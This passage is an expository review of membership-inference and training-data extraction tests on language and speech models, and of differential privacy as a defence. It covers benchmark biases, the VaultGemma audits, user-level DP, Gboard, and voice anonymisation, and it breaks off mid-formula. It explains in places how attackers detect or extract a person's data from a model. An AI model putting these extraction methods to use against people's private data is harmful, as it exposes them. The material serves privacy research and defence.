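The tester's recordings in this experiment could include some that the model had trained on, so memorization may have raised the scores. A real tester would also need recordings of similar people whose recordings the developer had definitely not used, to find out how high those people score.

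Tests on speaker recognisers, another kind of speech software, suggest that new recordings of a person can be enough to detect whether the software was trained on their voice. Training on a person should make the embeddings of their recordings unusually close to each other and far from other people's, and the test in *SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) looks for this pattern. With ten recordings per person, none of them from the training data, it identified 10.2% of training speakers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Researchers have also run membership tests on transcription software.

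### Why many tests on language models were misleading

Tests on language models usually rely on the probabilities the model gives to a text, which are available for downloadable models but not for every commercial chatbot. The simplest test checks whether the loss is low, meaning that the model gives the text a high probability. The result can easily reflect how predictable the text is rather than whether the model trained on it, since a model can give a high probability to a cliché that wasn't in its training data and a low one to an odd sentence that was.

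Many early evaluations made the more serious mistake of comparing members and non-members that also differed in other ways. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles written after 1 January 2023 as non-members. The two groups differ in subject and wording, so a test can tell them apart without detecting any effect of training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers showed this with a classifier that looked only at which words each article contained and never used the language model. It caught 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best membership test.

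Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the tests barely beat guessing in most fairer comparisons. They attributed this to the models training on very large datasets with few passes over each text, and to many texts supposedly outside the training data overlapping heavily with text in it.

Removing that overlap can create another bias, because deleting every non-member that resembles a training text leaves only unusual non-members. On some data filtered this way, a simple word-counting classifier separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.86 without using the model.

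Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by using models saved partway through training. The members were texts the model had already seen, and the non-members were texts that came later in the same randomly shuffled data. Classifiers without access to the model could not tell the two groups apart, which confirmed that the comparison was fair. Six published tests did no better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

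Hubble's random insertions give an equally fair comparison and also show the effect of repetition. Wei and colleagues ran four standard tests on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the highest AUC from the four tests.

| Copies in the training text | Passages from unpopular books | Invented biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 |
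| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These tests can therefore barely detect someone whose text appears once in the training data, but are almost certain to detect someone whose text appears 64 times.

### Stronger tests of single documents

Standard tests might fail because they are poor tests, or because one document leaves too little evidence. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations with a test that few outsiders could afford. They trained 128 reference models on random halves of a dataset, so some had seen a given document and others had not. They checked which group's losses on the document were closer to the target model's.

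This worked better than guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that made one pass over a dataset of the usual size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion. Repetition again raised the AUC, from 0.620 to 0.744 when a model with 44 million parameters made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect a document and how easily they could extract it. Of the 1,000 documents that looked most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But extracting even the easiest of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

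In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of a single exposure in a full-size training run. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with thousands of documents inserted. To select these, they paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair. The institute's original model was a near-perfect reference because it had trained on the same text in the same order without the insertions. Each document's score was the difference between the average log-probabilities that the two models gave its tokens.

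Among 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted document scored higher than its partner 85.4% of the time, so one exposure leaves a measurable trace. But across all the documents, the AUC was 0.767, and the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

This gets worse when most of the documents tested are non-members, meaning they were not in the training data. Suppose someone tests a million documents, of which 0.2% are members. The basic test would correctly flag 76 of the 2,000 members and falsely flag 9,980 non-members, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents would be members.

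Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic test caught 52% of short posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Papers were easier to detect when they were repeated. The share caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, though the figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each.

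An outsider would not have such a good reference model. A model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good, with an AUC of 0.745, but few developers publish enough for anyone to train one. The AUC was 0.603 with the institute's public model from before the final stage as the reference, and at most 0.566 without any reference.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, trained the target model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the documents under test. They expected it to more easily recover text it had already seen. This method requires the model's weights. Its AUC was 0.924 on scientific papers, but the non-members were later papers, as in the flawed benchmarks. One older test scored 0.374 on the same papers, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that the two groups differed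 in more than membership. On a set of Wikipedia articles designed to reduce differences in date, the new method scored 0.606.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models leak more about their training data than models with only their original training. Detecting whether a single record was used can still be unreliable. On a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, the better of two tests in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) identified 12.2% of the records used in training while wrongly flagging 1% of those that weren't.

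### All of one author's documents

The trace that was too weak to identify one document in the OLMo experiment was strong enough to identify a small collection. Banaei and colleagues compared inserted documents with their matched partners. The average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the usual formula gives

*number of pairs = ((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2*

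so 13 pairs are enough. With the weaker public reference model, the number rises to 87. That is out of reach for most novelists but not for a journalist or a prolific blogger. The model's later training as a chatbot would not have hidden the evidence, since 89% of the average effect remained after it.

However, the comparison documents have to closely match the documents being tested. In the experiment, adding many scientific papers to the training data also raised the probability that the model assigned to papers that were not added. This increase was larger than the additional increase from including a particular paper. When the team compared 13 papers that were not in the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection does not correct this error, because the error affects every paper in the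 same direction.

A crime writer could make the same mistake by comparing their published novels with someone else's unpublished poems, since a model trained on other crime novels would also favour the writer's novels. The writer's own unpublished chapters from the same period would be a better comparison. The collections in the experiment also mixed documents by many people. One author's works resemble each other more, so their errors may be less independent and the author may need more than 13.

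Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested for a person directly, using only writing that the model had not trained on. For *m* samples of someone's writing, their score is

*T = (1/m) × [log(p(x₁)/r(x₁)) + … + log(p(x_m)/r(x_m))]*

Here *p* is the probability of a sample under the fine-tuned model and *r* is its probability under the model before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model assigns a higher probability to a person's new emails than the original model did, the fine-tuning data may have included that person's older emails.

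Researchers fine-tuned models on comments from Reddit users, articles from news sites, and emails from 136 Enron staff. They kept a tenth of each person's or site's text out of training and gave it to the tester, who tried to detect whether the rest had been used. Detection was nearly perfect in some cases and worked well on the Enron emails. People were easier to detect when their writing had a recurring feature, such as an email signature or a favourite phrase.

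Kandpal and colleagues also worked out how the score depends on a person's share of the data. If both models fit their data perfectly, and the reference has learned from everyone except that person, then

*average score ≤ α × D*

where *α* is the person's share and *D* measures how much their writing differs from everyone else's. Suppose *D* is 5. Someone who supplies 2% of the data has an average score of at most 0.1, and someone who supplies 0.02% has at most 0.001. Real models do not fit perfectly, and random differences between them can easily hide such a small score.

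This partly supports the popular claim, because adding contributors who supply similar amounts reduces each person's share. But the protection is weaker for a person with an unusual style, who has a larger *D*, and for one who supplies far more than the others, who keeps a large *α* however many people join.

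## Differential privacy in language models

*Differential privacy* (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change what a training process produces. The limit holds for the most unusual unit in the data as well as the most ordinary. Having many contributors does not provide this guarantee on its own. How much DP protects a person depends largely on what the developer counts as one unit.

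### The definition

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset, then trains it again with one unit removed. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. DP requires every possible outcome to be almost as likely with the unit as without it. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition, called *(ε, δ)-DP*. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one unit, and any set *S* of possible outcomes of the training process *A*,

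*Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ*

The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At *ε* = 0.1, an outcome can be at most about 1.1 times as likely with the unit as without it, and at *ε* = 2, at most about 7.4 times as likely. The number *δ* (delta) allows a small extra difference, and developers usually set it far below one in a million.

The definition directly limits detection. If *S* is the set of models for which some test answers "in", then

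*share of members caught ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ*

At *ε* = 2, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most 7.4% of members, even if the tester has the model's weights and all the other training data. The same guarantee limits how often a model reproduces training data. If an attack would produce someone's phone number once in a million tries from models that never saw it, training on one unit containing the number can raise that to at most about 7 in a million.

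Differential privacy limits only the effect of the unit it protects, such as a single web page. If ten other pages give the same phone number, a model can learn it from them.

### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, an example that the model predicts badly can push the weights very hard. *DP-SGD*, the usual method of private training, caps that push and then hides it:

1. The program picks a random batch, in which every unit has the same small chance of being included.
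2. It computes a separate gradient for each unit and *clips* it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length *C* down to *C*.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise to the total, and divides by the batch size.
4. It uses the result to update the weights, then starts again with a new batch.
5. A separate calculation, called *privacy accounting*, combines the privacy cost of all the steps into one *ε* and one *δ*.

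For a batch of *B* units with gradients *g₁, …, g_B*, each update uses

*(1/B) × [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise]*

The noise is different for each weight and has a standard deviation of *σC*, where the developer chooses *σ* to reach the desired *ε*.

VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, is a full-scale example of this method. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* a *σ* of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 text sequences over 100,000 steps. Including one sequence shifts the total by at most *C*, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.614*C*. Someone who saw the noisy total from a single step and knew everything else in the batch would therefore be trying to detect a shift of at most 1.6 standard deviations.

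Random sampling hides the sequence further. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a given sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in each batch. It would have appeared in about four of the 100,000 steps, and an attacker would not know which ones.

Training on a large corpus without differential privacy usually dilutes the influence of one person's text, as Hubble showed, but an unusual passage may not be diluted. DP-SGD puts a fixed limit on the influence of every sequence, however unusual.

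### Why more contributors help

The noise in the total depends on *C* and *σ*, not on the number of contributors. A developer with twice as much data can double the batch size without making any one sequence more likely to be included. Dividing by the larger batch then halves the noise in each update, so the model loses less accuracy under the same guarantee.

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, isolated this effect by changing only the privacy accounting. They trained a model on news articles, treating each website as one contributor, and set the noise as if 7,417, 74,170 or 741,700 websites had contributed, keeping *ε* at 4. The more contributors they assumed, the less noise they needed and the better the model predicted new articles. Because the extra contributors were hypothetical, the improvement came entirely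 from the reduced noise.

Training on more people reduces the accuracy lost to privacy protection faster than training on more text from each person. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* proves this for several kinds of learning problem. The accuracy lost by protecting all of a person's data falls in proportion to *1/n*, where *n* is the number of people, but only to *1/√m*, where *m* is the number of examples from each person. Ten times as many people would cut the loss to a tenth, while ten times as much data from each person would cut it to about a third.

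Differential privacy offers the strongest form of the claim that training on many contributors protects each of them. Having many contributors protects them only because the developer also clips gradients and adds noise, and it protects each person fully only if a single privacy unit covers all of that person's data.

### One sequence is not one person

VaultGemma's guarantee is an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 760 words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together. It also included some documents in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units.

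In their blog post on *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain what this means in practice. The model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They add that protecting all of a user's data together is better when a developer can tell which data belong to whom.

A standard rule called *group privacy* extends the guarantee to someone whose data fill *k* sequences:

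*ε for the person = kε*

*δ for the person = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)*

For five sequences, *ε* rises from 2 to 10, so the factor by which an outcome's probability can change rises from about 7 to about 22,000. *δ* also rises, to about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷.

| Sequences from or about the person | *ε* | Largest factor | Most members a test could catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
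| 2 | 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,026 | Over 99.99% |

(The definition also applies with the two datasets swapped, which gives the limits in the last two rows.)

The formula rules out almost nothing once three sequences are involved. A local politician could easily appear in five news reports, and a novel of 160,000 tokens fills at least 157 sequences.

A weak bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't prove that a model leaks a person's data. In that case, all of the person's sequences change the weights as much as clipping allows, in the same direction, and the attacker knows everything else. The general formula can also overstate the risk because it ignores how DP-SGD works. Charles and colleagues derived an exact calculation for DP-SGD, in which *ε* grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples per person in the settings they plotted. Under the general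 formula, with *δ* held fixed, it grew exponentially. Where the bound is too weak to be useful, only experiments can show how much the model reveals.

### Testing VaultGemma

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of VaultGemma's training text. They detected no memorization, even when they counted outputs that differed from the original text by up to 10%. The same test did detect memorization in every Gemma model in the comparison that Google had trained without DP.

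The samples came from across the whole training set, so the test provides little evidence about heavily repeated text, where the guarantee is weakest. Diwan, Wang and Alabi examined such text in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They chose passages with only one continuation in the collection and excluded those that merely repeat themselves.

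| Model | Completed exactly | Completed with under 10% edits |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, the exact rate rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B.

These figures suggest that DP reduced the copying of repeated text by about 30% without stopping it. But Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not tell whether or how often each passage appeared in it. They also had no controls, so some of the 7.6% may be text predictable enough for the model to produce without having memorized it. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data, but it has about twice as many parameters, and larger models memorize more, so some of its higher rate may come from its size rather than the lack of DP.

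Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a code of 40 effectively random characters, VaultGemma completed the second half correctly. This is hard to explain as a guess, so unless the prompt contained the answer, the model must have memorized it. That does not break the differential privacy guarantee, because copies of the hash in different sequences count separately.

Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts that asked for the contact details of people with common first names, and two of the answers matched real people. This is weak evidence of memorization, because a common name combined with a well-known employer may match someone by chance. The researchers do not present it as proof.

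### Personal details repeated up to 50 times

A controlled experiment avoids both problems with that audit. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models three times under each of three conditions: ordinary training, clipping without noise, and DP-SGD with an *ε* of 5. Then they gave each model the text before a planted detail and checked whether it produced the detail.

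| Model | Ordinary training, 10 copies | Ordinary training, 50 copies | Clipping only, 50 copies | DP-SGD, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% |

DP-SGD allowed no extractions in 9,600 tests across all models, runs and numbers of copies. Ten random attempts per detail also recovered nothing. This held even at 50 copies, where the general group-privacy formula gives an *ε* of 250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. A stronger attack might still extract something.

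Clipping alone delayed extraction in some models but did not prevent it, so the noise was essential. Private training also protects only the data it covers. Google trained VaultGemma with DP from the start, but after ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed nearly half of the details that appeared 50 times.

A model can avoid leaking its training data by failing to learn from it, so the models' accuracy also matters. In the main experiment, DP-SGD greatly reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma fell from 54% to 32%, which is about what guessing among the three possible answers would score. But in a second experiment, with training settings chosen separately for each model, Gemma 2 2B fell only from 87% to 79%. It scored 0.96 out of 1 at finding personal details in a passage, compared with 0.995 without DP,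 and Noor and colleagues still extracted nothing.

Detection also failed in the second experiment, where the AUC of a membership test on Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.98 to 0.49. Results were similar for *ε* values of 3, 5 and 8. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) likewise found that even a fairly high *ε* greatly reduced both extraction and detection in older GPT-2 models.

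The zero reported by Noor and colleagues and the 7.6% reported by Diwan and colleagues can both be right. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur thousands of times on the wider web, far more than the 50 copies in the fine-tuning experiment.

### What private training costs

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019.

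| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on trivia, which depends on remembering particular facts. Part of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer training methods rather than from DP. Sinha and McKenna judge VaultGemma to be about as useful overall as models from about five years earlier that were trained without DP.

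*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that VaultGemma also makes more false statements. The researchers had models write encyclopedia articles from a title, then used software to check each claim against the Wikipedia article with that title. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles were written after its training. Where VaultGemma lacked information, it made false claims instead of leaving the information out.

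The same team measured how often a fact must recur before a model can learn it privately. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With enough noise for an *ε* of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The experiment used only a few facts, and DP-SGD works much better with large datasets, so the 900 figure does not apply to VaultGemma.

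DP-SGD hides obscure facts whether they are private or public. If an address and the date of a minor battle each appear on only one web page, it hides both. If Feldman's argument about rare examples extends to language models, some of the loss of public facts is unavoidable.

### Protecting everything from one user

*User-level DP* treats all the data from one person as a single unit. The two datasets in the definition then differ by everything that person supplied, so the guarantee doesn't weaken when someone contributes more. Developers mainly use it for fine-tuning, where they often know which account each text came from. There are two main algorithms for user-level DP.

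In *example-level sampling*, the developer keeps at most *k* texts from each user and runs ordinary DP-SGD on them, with enough extra noise to protect all *k* as a group. In *user-level sampling*, the developer samples random users instead of random texts, averages the gradients from several of each user's texts, clips that average and adds noise. A user who supplies 5,000 texts therefore has no more influence on an update than one who supplies five.

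Choosing *k* is difficult because people contribute such different amounts. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender wrote 2 messages and the most prolific wrote 5,049. A limit of 10 discards nearly everything from the most prolific sender, but a higher limit adds noise to protect a few heavy contributors at everyone's expense. With a limit of 10 and an *ε* of 8, a small GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 28.5 on new emails, compared with 19.5 without DP. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

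Charles and colleagues compared the algorithms on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, using a model with 350 million parameters. User-level sampling did at least as well as example-level sampling in every setting, and its advantage was largest when *ε* was small or computing power was plentiful. Fine-tuning with either algorithm gave better results than no fine-tuning. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, say that earlier methods of example-level sampling added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. They recommend setting *k* to the median number of texts per user.

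The experiments shuffled the data, but the privacy accounting assumed random sampling. This shortcut can make the real protection weaker than the calculated *ε* implies, and Charles and colleagues warn against using the shortcut to report guarantees for sensitive data.

User-level differential privacy protects the data a person supplies, but not what others write about them. If twelve colleagues mention someone's illness in their emails, that information is part of the colleagues' data, so the person's own guarantee does not cover it.

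### Phone keyboards

Google and Microsoft use differential privacy in keyboards that suggest the next word. Google's Gboard trains through *federated learning*, in which each phone computes a change to the model from its owner's typing and sends only that change to a server. The server combines the changes from thousands of phones, using clipping and noise.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe more than twenty such models, with at least 6,500 phones taking part in each training round. The unit of privacy is everything one device contributes. For seven models that rank possible words, the published *ε* ranges from 5.13 to 9.56, with a *δ* of 10⁻¹⁰. These values are higher than VaultGemma's *ε* of 2, but they apply to a much larger unit. For someone whose text fills five training sequences, VaultGemma's bound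 is 10, while a Gboard bound of 9 covers all the typing a phone contributed.

A larger population of phones generally meant a stronger guarantee. The Russian ranking model drew on about 6.6 million phones and had an *ε* of 5.13, while the model for Portugal drew on about 830,000 and had an *ε* of 9.56. When more phones are available, each one has to take part less often. The Russian model trained for twice as many rounds as the Portuguese one, but no phone took part more than three times, compared with up to seven times in Portugal.

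For its word-prediction models, Google reports another measure of privacy loss, *zCDP*, written *ρ*. The standard conversion gives an upper limit on *ε*:

*ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))*

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a new English model for Gboard with a *ρ* of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. At a *δ* of 10⁻¹⁰, this lowers the limit on *ε* from about 8.3 to 4.7. Google trained the new model in three weeks instead of two months, and in a live test it did not make typing measurably slower or less accurate. Publishing simple statistics can cause even less privacy loss. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports an *ε* of 0.315 for a list of new words that people often type.

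In experiments for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard, DP reduced accuracy less when the training data came from more users. Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, fine-tuned the same design of model with and without DP, aiming for an *ε* of 14. With 1.9 million users, DP lowered the share of next words predicted correctly from 17.05% to 16.31%. With 6.8 million users, the share fell only from 17.27% to 17.17%. The larger experiment also used more general text for the initial training, so the extra users may not fully explain the smaller drop.

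Heavy typists may have weaker protection than SwiftKey's published *ε* implies. Some users supplied about 67,000 sentences and others only 20. The team gave every sentence the same chance of selection and included each user at most once per batch, so heavy typists took part far more often than others. The standard accounting for user-level sampling assumes that every user is equally likely to be selected.

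User-level DP suits phone keyboards because each phone's data usually come from one person. Web pages rarely carry a reliable record of who wrote them, let alone everyone they describe, so a developer training on the web cannot easily make each person the unit of protection. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model a year after its release, and its guarantee covers training sequences rather than people.

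## Differential privacy for voices

Differential privacy (DP) can protect speakers in two ways. A developer can train a speech model with it, which limits what the model reveals about the people in its training recordings. Someone sharing a recording can also use it to disguise the speaker, with a mathematical limit on how well anyone can work out who was talking.

### Training a voice generator privately

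Cai and colleagues could tell from a fine-tuned voice model's output whose recordings it had been trained on. They repeated the test on CosyVoice2 after fine-tuning it on the VCTK recordings with DP-SGD, a differentially private training method.

| Training | AUC for speakers | Speakers caught at 1% false positives | AUC for single recordings | Recordings caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
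| Ordinary | 0.980 | 85.3% | 0.896 | 28.1% |
| DP-SGD, *ε* = 10 | 0.543 | 1.5% | 0.534 | 0.6% |
| DP-SGD, *ε* = 4 | 0.533 | 0.8% | 0.518 | 1.0% |

After private training, the tester did little better than guessing. But the result would be the same if the model had learned nothing from fine-tuning, and CosyVoice2 would still produce speech in that case because it could already clone voices. Cai and colleagues warn that DP-SGD usually reduces speech quality somewhat, but they did not report how the private models sounded or whether fine-tuning had improved them. Poor speech or failed learning may therefore explain part of the drop in the tester's success. The experiment was also small for DP-SGD. It used 5,000 recordings, while a single VaultGemma batch contains about a hundred times as many sequences.

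They also did not state which privacy unit the guarantee covers. The standard method they cite protects one training example, which here would be one recording. The 5,000 recordings came from fewer than 50 people, so each person supplied more than 100 on average. Under the general group-privacy formula, an *ε* of 4 for one recording becomes 400 for 100 recordings, which is too weak to offer meaningful protection. If the unit was a recording, the low AUC for speakers is an experimental result that no useful privacy guarantee supports.

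Differentially private training does not prevent imitation from a sample either, because the user supplies the recording. A voice generator trained with perfect privacy could still clone a contributor's voice from a few seconds of a podcast.

### Speech recognition with speaker-level privacy

Protecting everything one speaker contributes requires far more people. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023) at Apple tried to provide this protection for a model that transcribes speech. They simulated federated learning, the method behind Gboard, and treated each speaker as one user.

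The experiment started with a model trained without DP on 100 hours of audiobooks. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, this model got 61.2% of words wrong. Further training on 34,753 English speakers from that collection cut the error rate to 19.1% without noise, and to 20.4% or 23.7% with noise, depending on the amount.

Much of this accuracy came from a change in the clipping. When the team set a single cap on the length of each user's whole update, the error rate was 31.1% at the smaller amount of noise. Some layers of the network receive much smaller updates than others, so the noise swamped those updates. Capping each layer's update separately, with higher caps for larger layers, lowered the error rate to 20.4%.

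With only 34,753 speakers, however, neither amount of noise gave any real protection. The table shows how *ε* depends on the number of users with the smaller amount of noise and a *δ* of 10⁻⁹.

| Users | Users in each training round | *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 34,753 | 1,024 | 120 million |
| 7 million | 204,800 | 42 |
| 70 million | 204,800 | 7.2 |
| 695 million | 204,800 | 3.7 |

The noise in the averaged update is the same in every row. One person makes up a 1,024th of the average in the first row and a 204,800th in the others, so the same noise hides them 200 times better. Going from 7 million users to 70 million improves privacy because each person takes part in about 6 rounds instead of 59. With the larger noise, 7 million users are enough for an *ε* of 4.5.

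Pelikan and colleagues trained only on the 34,753 real speakers. They calculated the other rows by assuming that accuracy would stay the same with more users, so the loss in accuracy of 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points is a projection. It is plausible because larger groups improved accuracy in their experiments without noise. The guarantee does not protect the readers who recorded the 100 hours of audiobooks.

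Other work on private speech recognition offers weaker guarantees. *Sotto Voce* (2022) used an *ε* of 100 for each training step and advised against values that large. *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models* (2024) reached a total *ε* of 10. It set *δ* according to the number of training examples, which suggests that the guarantee covers one recording rather than one speaker.

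### Disguising a single recording

A person who shares a recording may not trust anyone else to add the noise. *Local differential privacy* therefore applies the randomness to each recording before it leaves its owner. For any two recordings *x* and *x′*, and any set *S* of possible outputs, the anonymisation software *A* must satisfy

*Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S]*

The two recordings can come from any two people, however different their voices. The limit also gives a minimum equal error rate (EER) for an attacker who tries to tell them apart. If the attacker makes both kinds of error at rate *r*, then *1 − r* can be at most *e^ε × r*, so

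*EER ≥ 1 / (1 + e^ε)*

An attacker's error rate can't fall below 27% at an *ε* of 1, but at an *ε* of 8 the minimum is 0.03%, which offers no practical protection.

Under local differential privacy, each recording needs enough noise to hide its speaker on its own, however many people share recordings. Having many contributors does help in training, where noise added once covers a whole batch.

Shamsabadi, Vauquier and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization*, built an early system of this kind. They first measured how much identity remained in the parts of a recording that anonymisers usually keep. A recogniser trained on the features that represent speech sounds identified the right person out of 921 with 97% accuracy. Accuracy was 37% using pitch alone. Adding noise to both, with *ε* set to 1 for each, cut these figures to 14% and 5%.

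The *ε* for speech sounds covered only one frame of about 10 milliseconds. Privacy losses add up across frames, and a typical recording in their data had 743 of them, so its total *ε* was 744. The practical protection was much better than this total implies. Against an attacker with a recogniser trained on disguised speech, the full system had an EER of 30%, compared with 15% for a similar system without noise, and transcription errors rose from 5% to 7%. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) reports difficulty keeping the same audiobook recordings intelligible in an attempt to reproduce the method with the noise applied slightly differently.

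### Adding noise to a voice

In *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) avoided the privacy loss per frame by discarding the original sound. Their software transcribes the recording and extracts a 2,048-number embedding of the speaker's voice. It randomly changes the embedding, then has a speech generator, Qwen3-TTS, read the transcript in the new voice. The speaker's pitch and timing never reach the output, so only the embedding needs protection.

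One version adds noise to the embedding in a random direction. The average length of the noise is

*2,048 × 37 / ε*

where 37 is the greatest distance the software allows between two embeddings. At an *ε* of 1, the noise is about 75,800 long, while a typical embedding is about 16. The two are equally long only at an *ε* of about 4,700. The real embeddings in VCTK were never more than 7.18 apart, so a limit fitted to those speakers would need about a fifth of the noise, but it would give no guarantee to someone with a more unusual voice.

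When the recordings contained different words, the attacker did little better than guessing at any *ε* below about 2,600. Tsaprazlis and colleagues suspect this is because the generator breaks down when it receives such a distorted embedding, often producing generic speech until it reaches its maximum length. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that transcription software got no more than 6% of words wrong at any noise level.

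A stricter test, which the team adapted from *VoxGuard* (2025), compares recordings of the same sentence. Embeddings also pick up some of the words, so differences in wording had been helping to hide the speaker. With five recordings of the suspect, the attacker's EER in this test was about 33% at an *ε* of 500. At an *ε* of 2,500, the attacker caught 20% to 30% of true matches while wrongly accepting only 1% of false ones, which means a group of speakers was still easy to identify, though the average error rate had not shown it.

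### Choosing a donor voice

The team's other version replaces the speaker's embedding with that of a real person from a public pool of 527 donors. It favours donors who sound like the speaker, but only slightly. If *sⱼ* is the cosine similarity between donor *j* and the speaker, the software picks that donor with probability

*exp(εsⱼ/4) / [exp(εs₁/4) + … + exp(εs₅₂₇/4)]*

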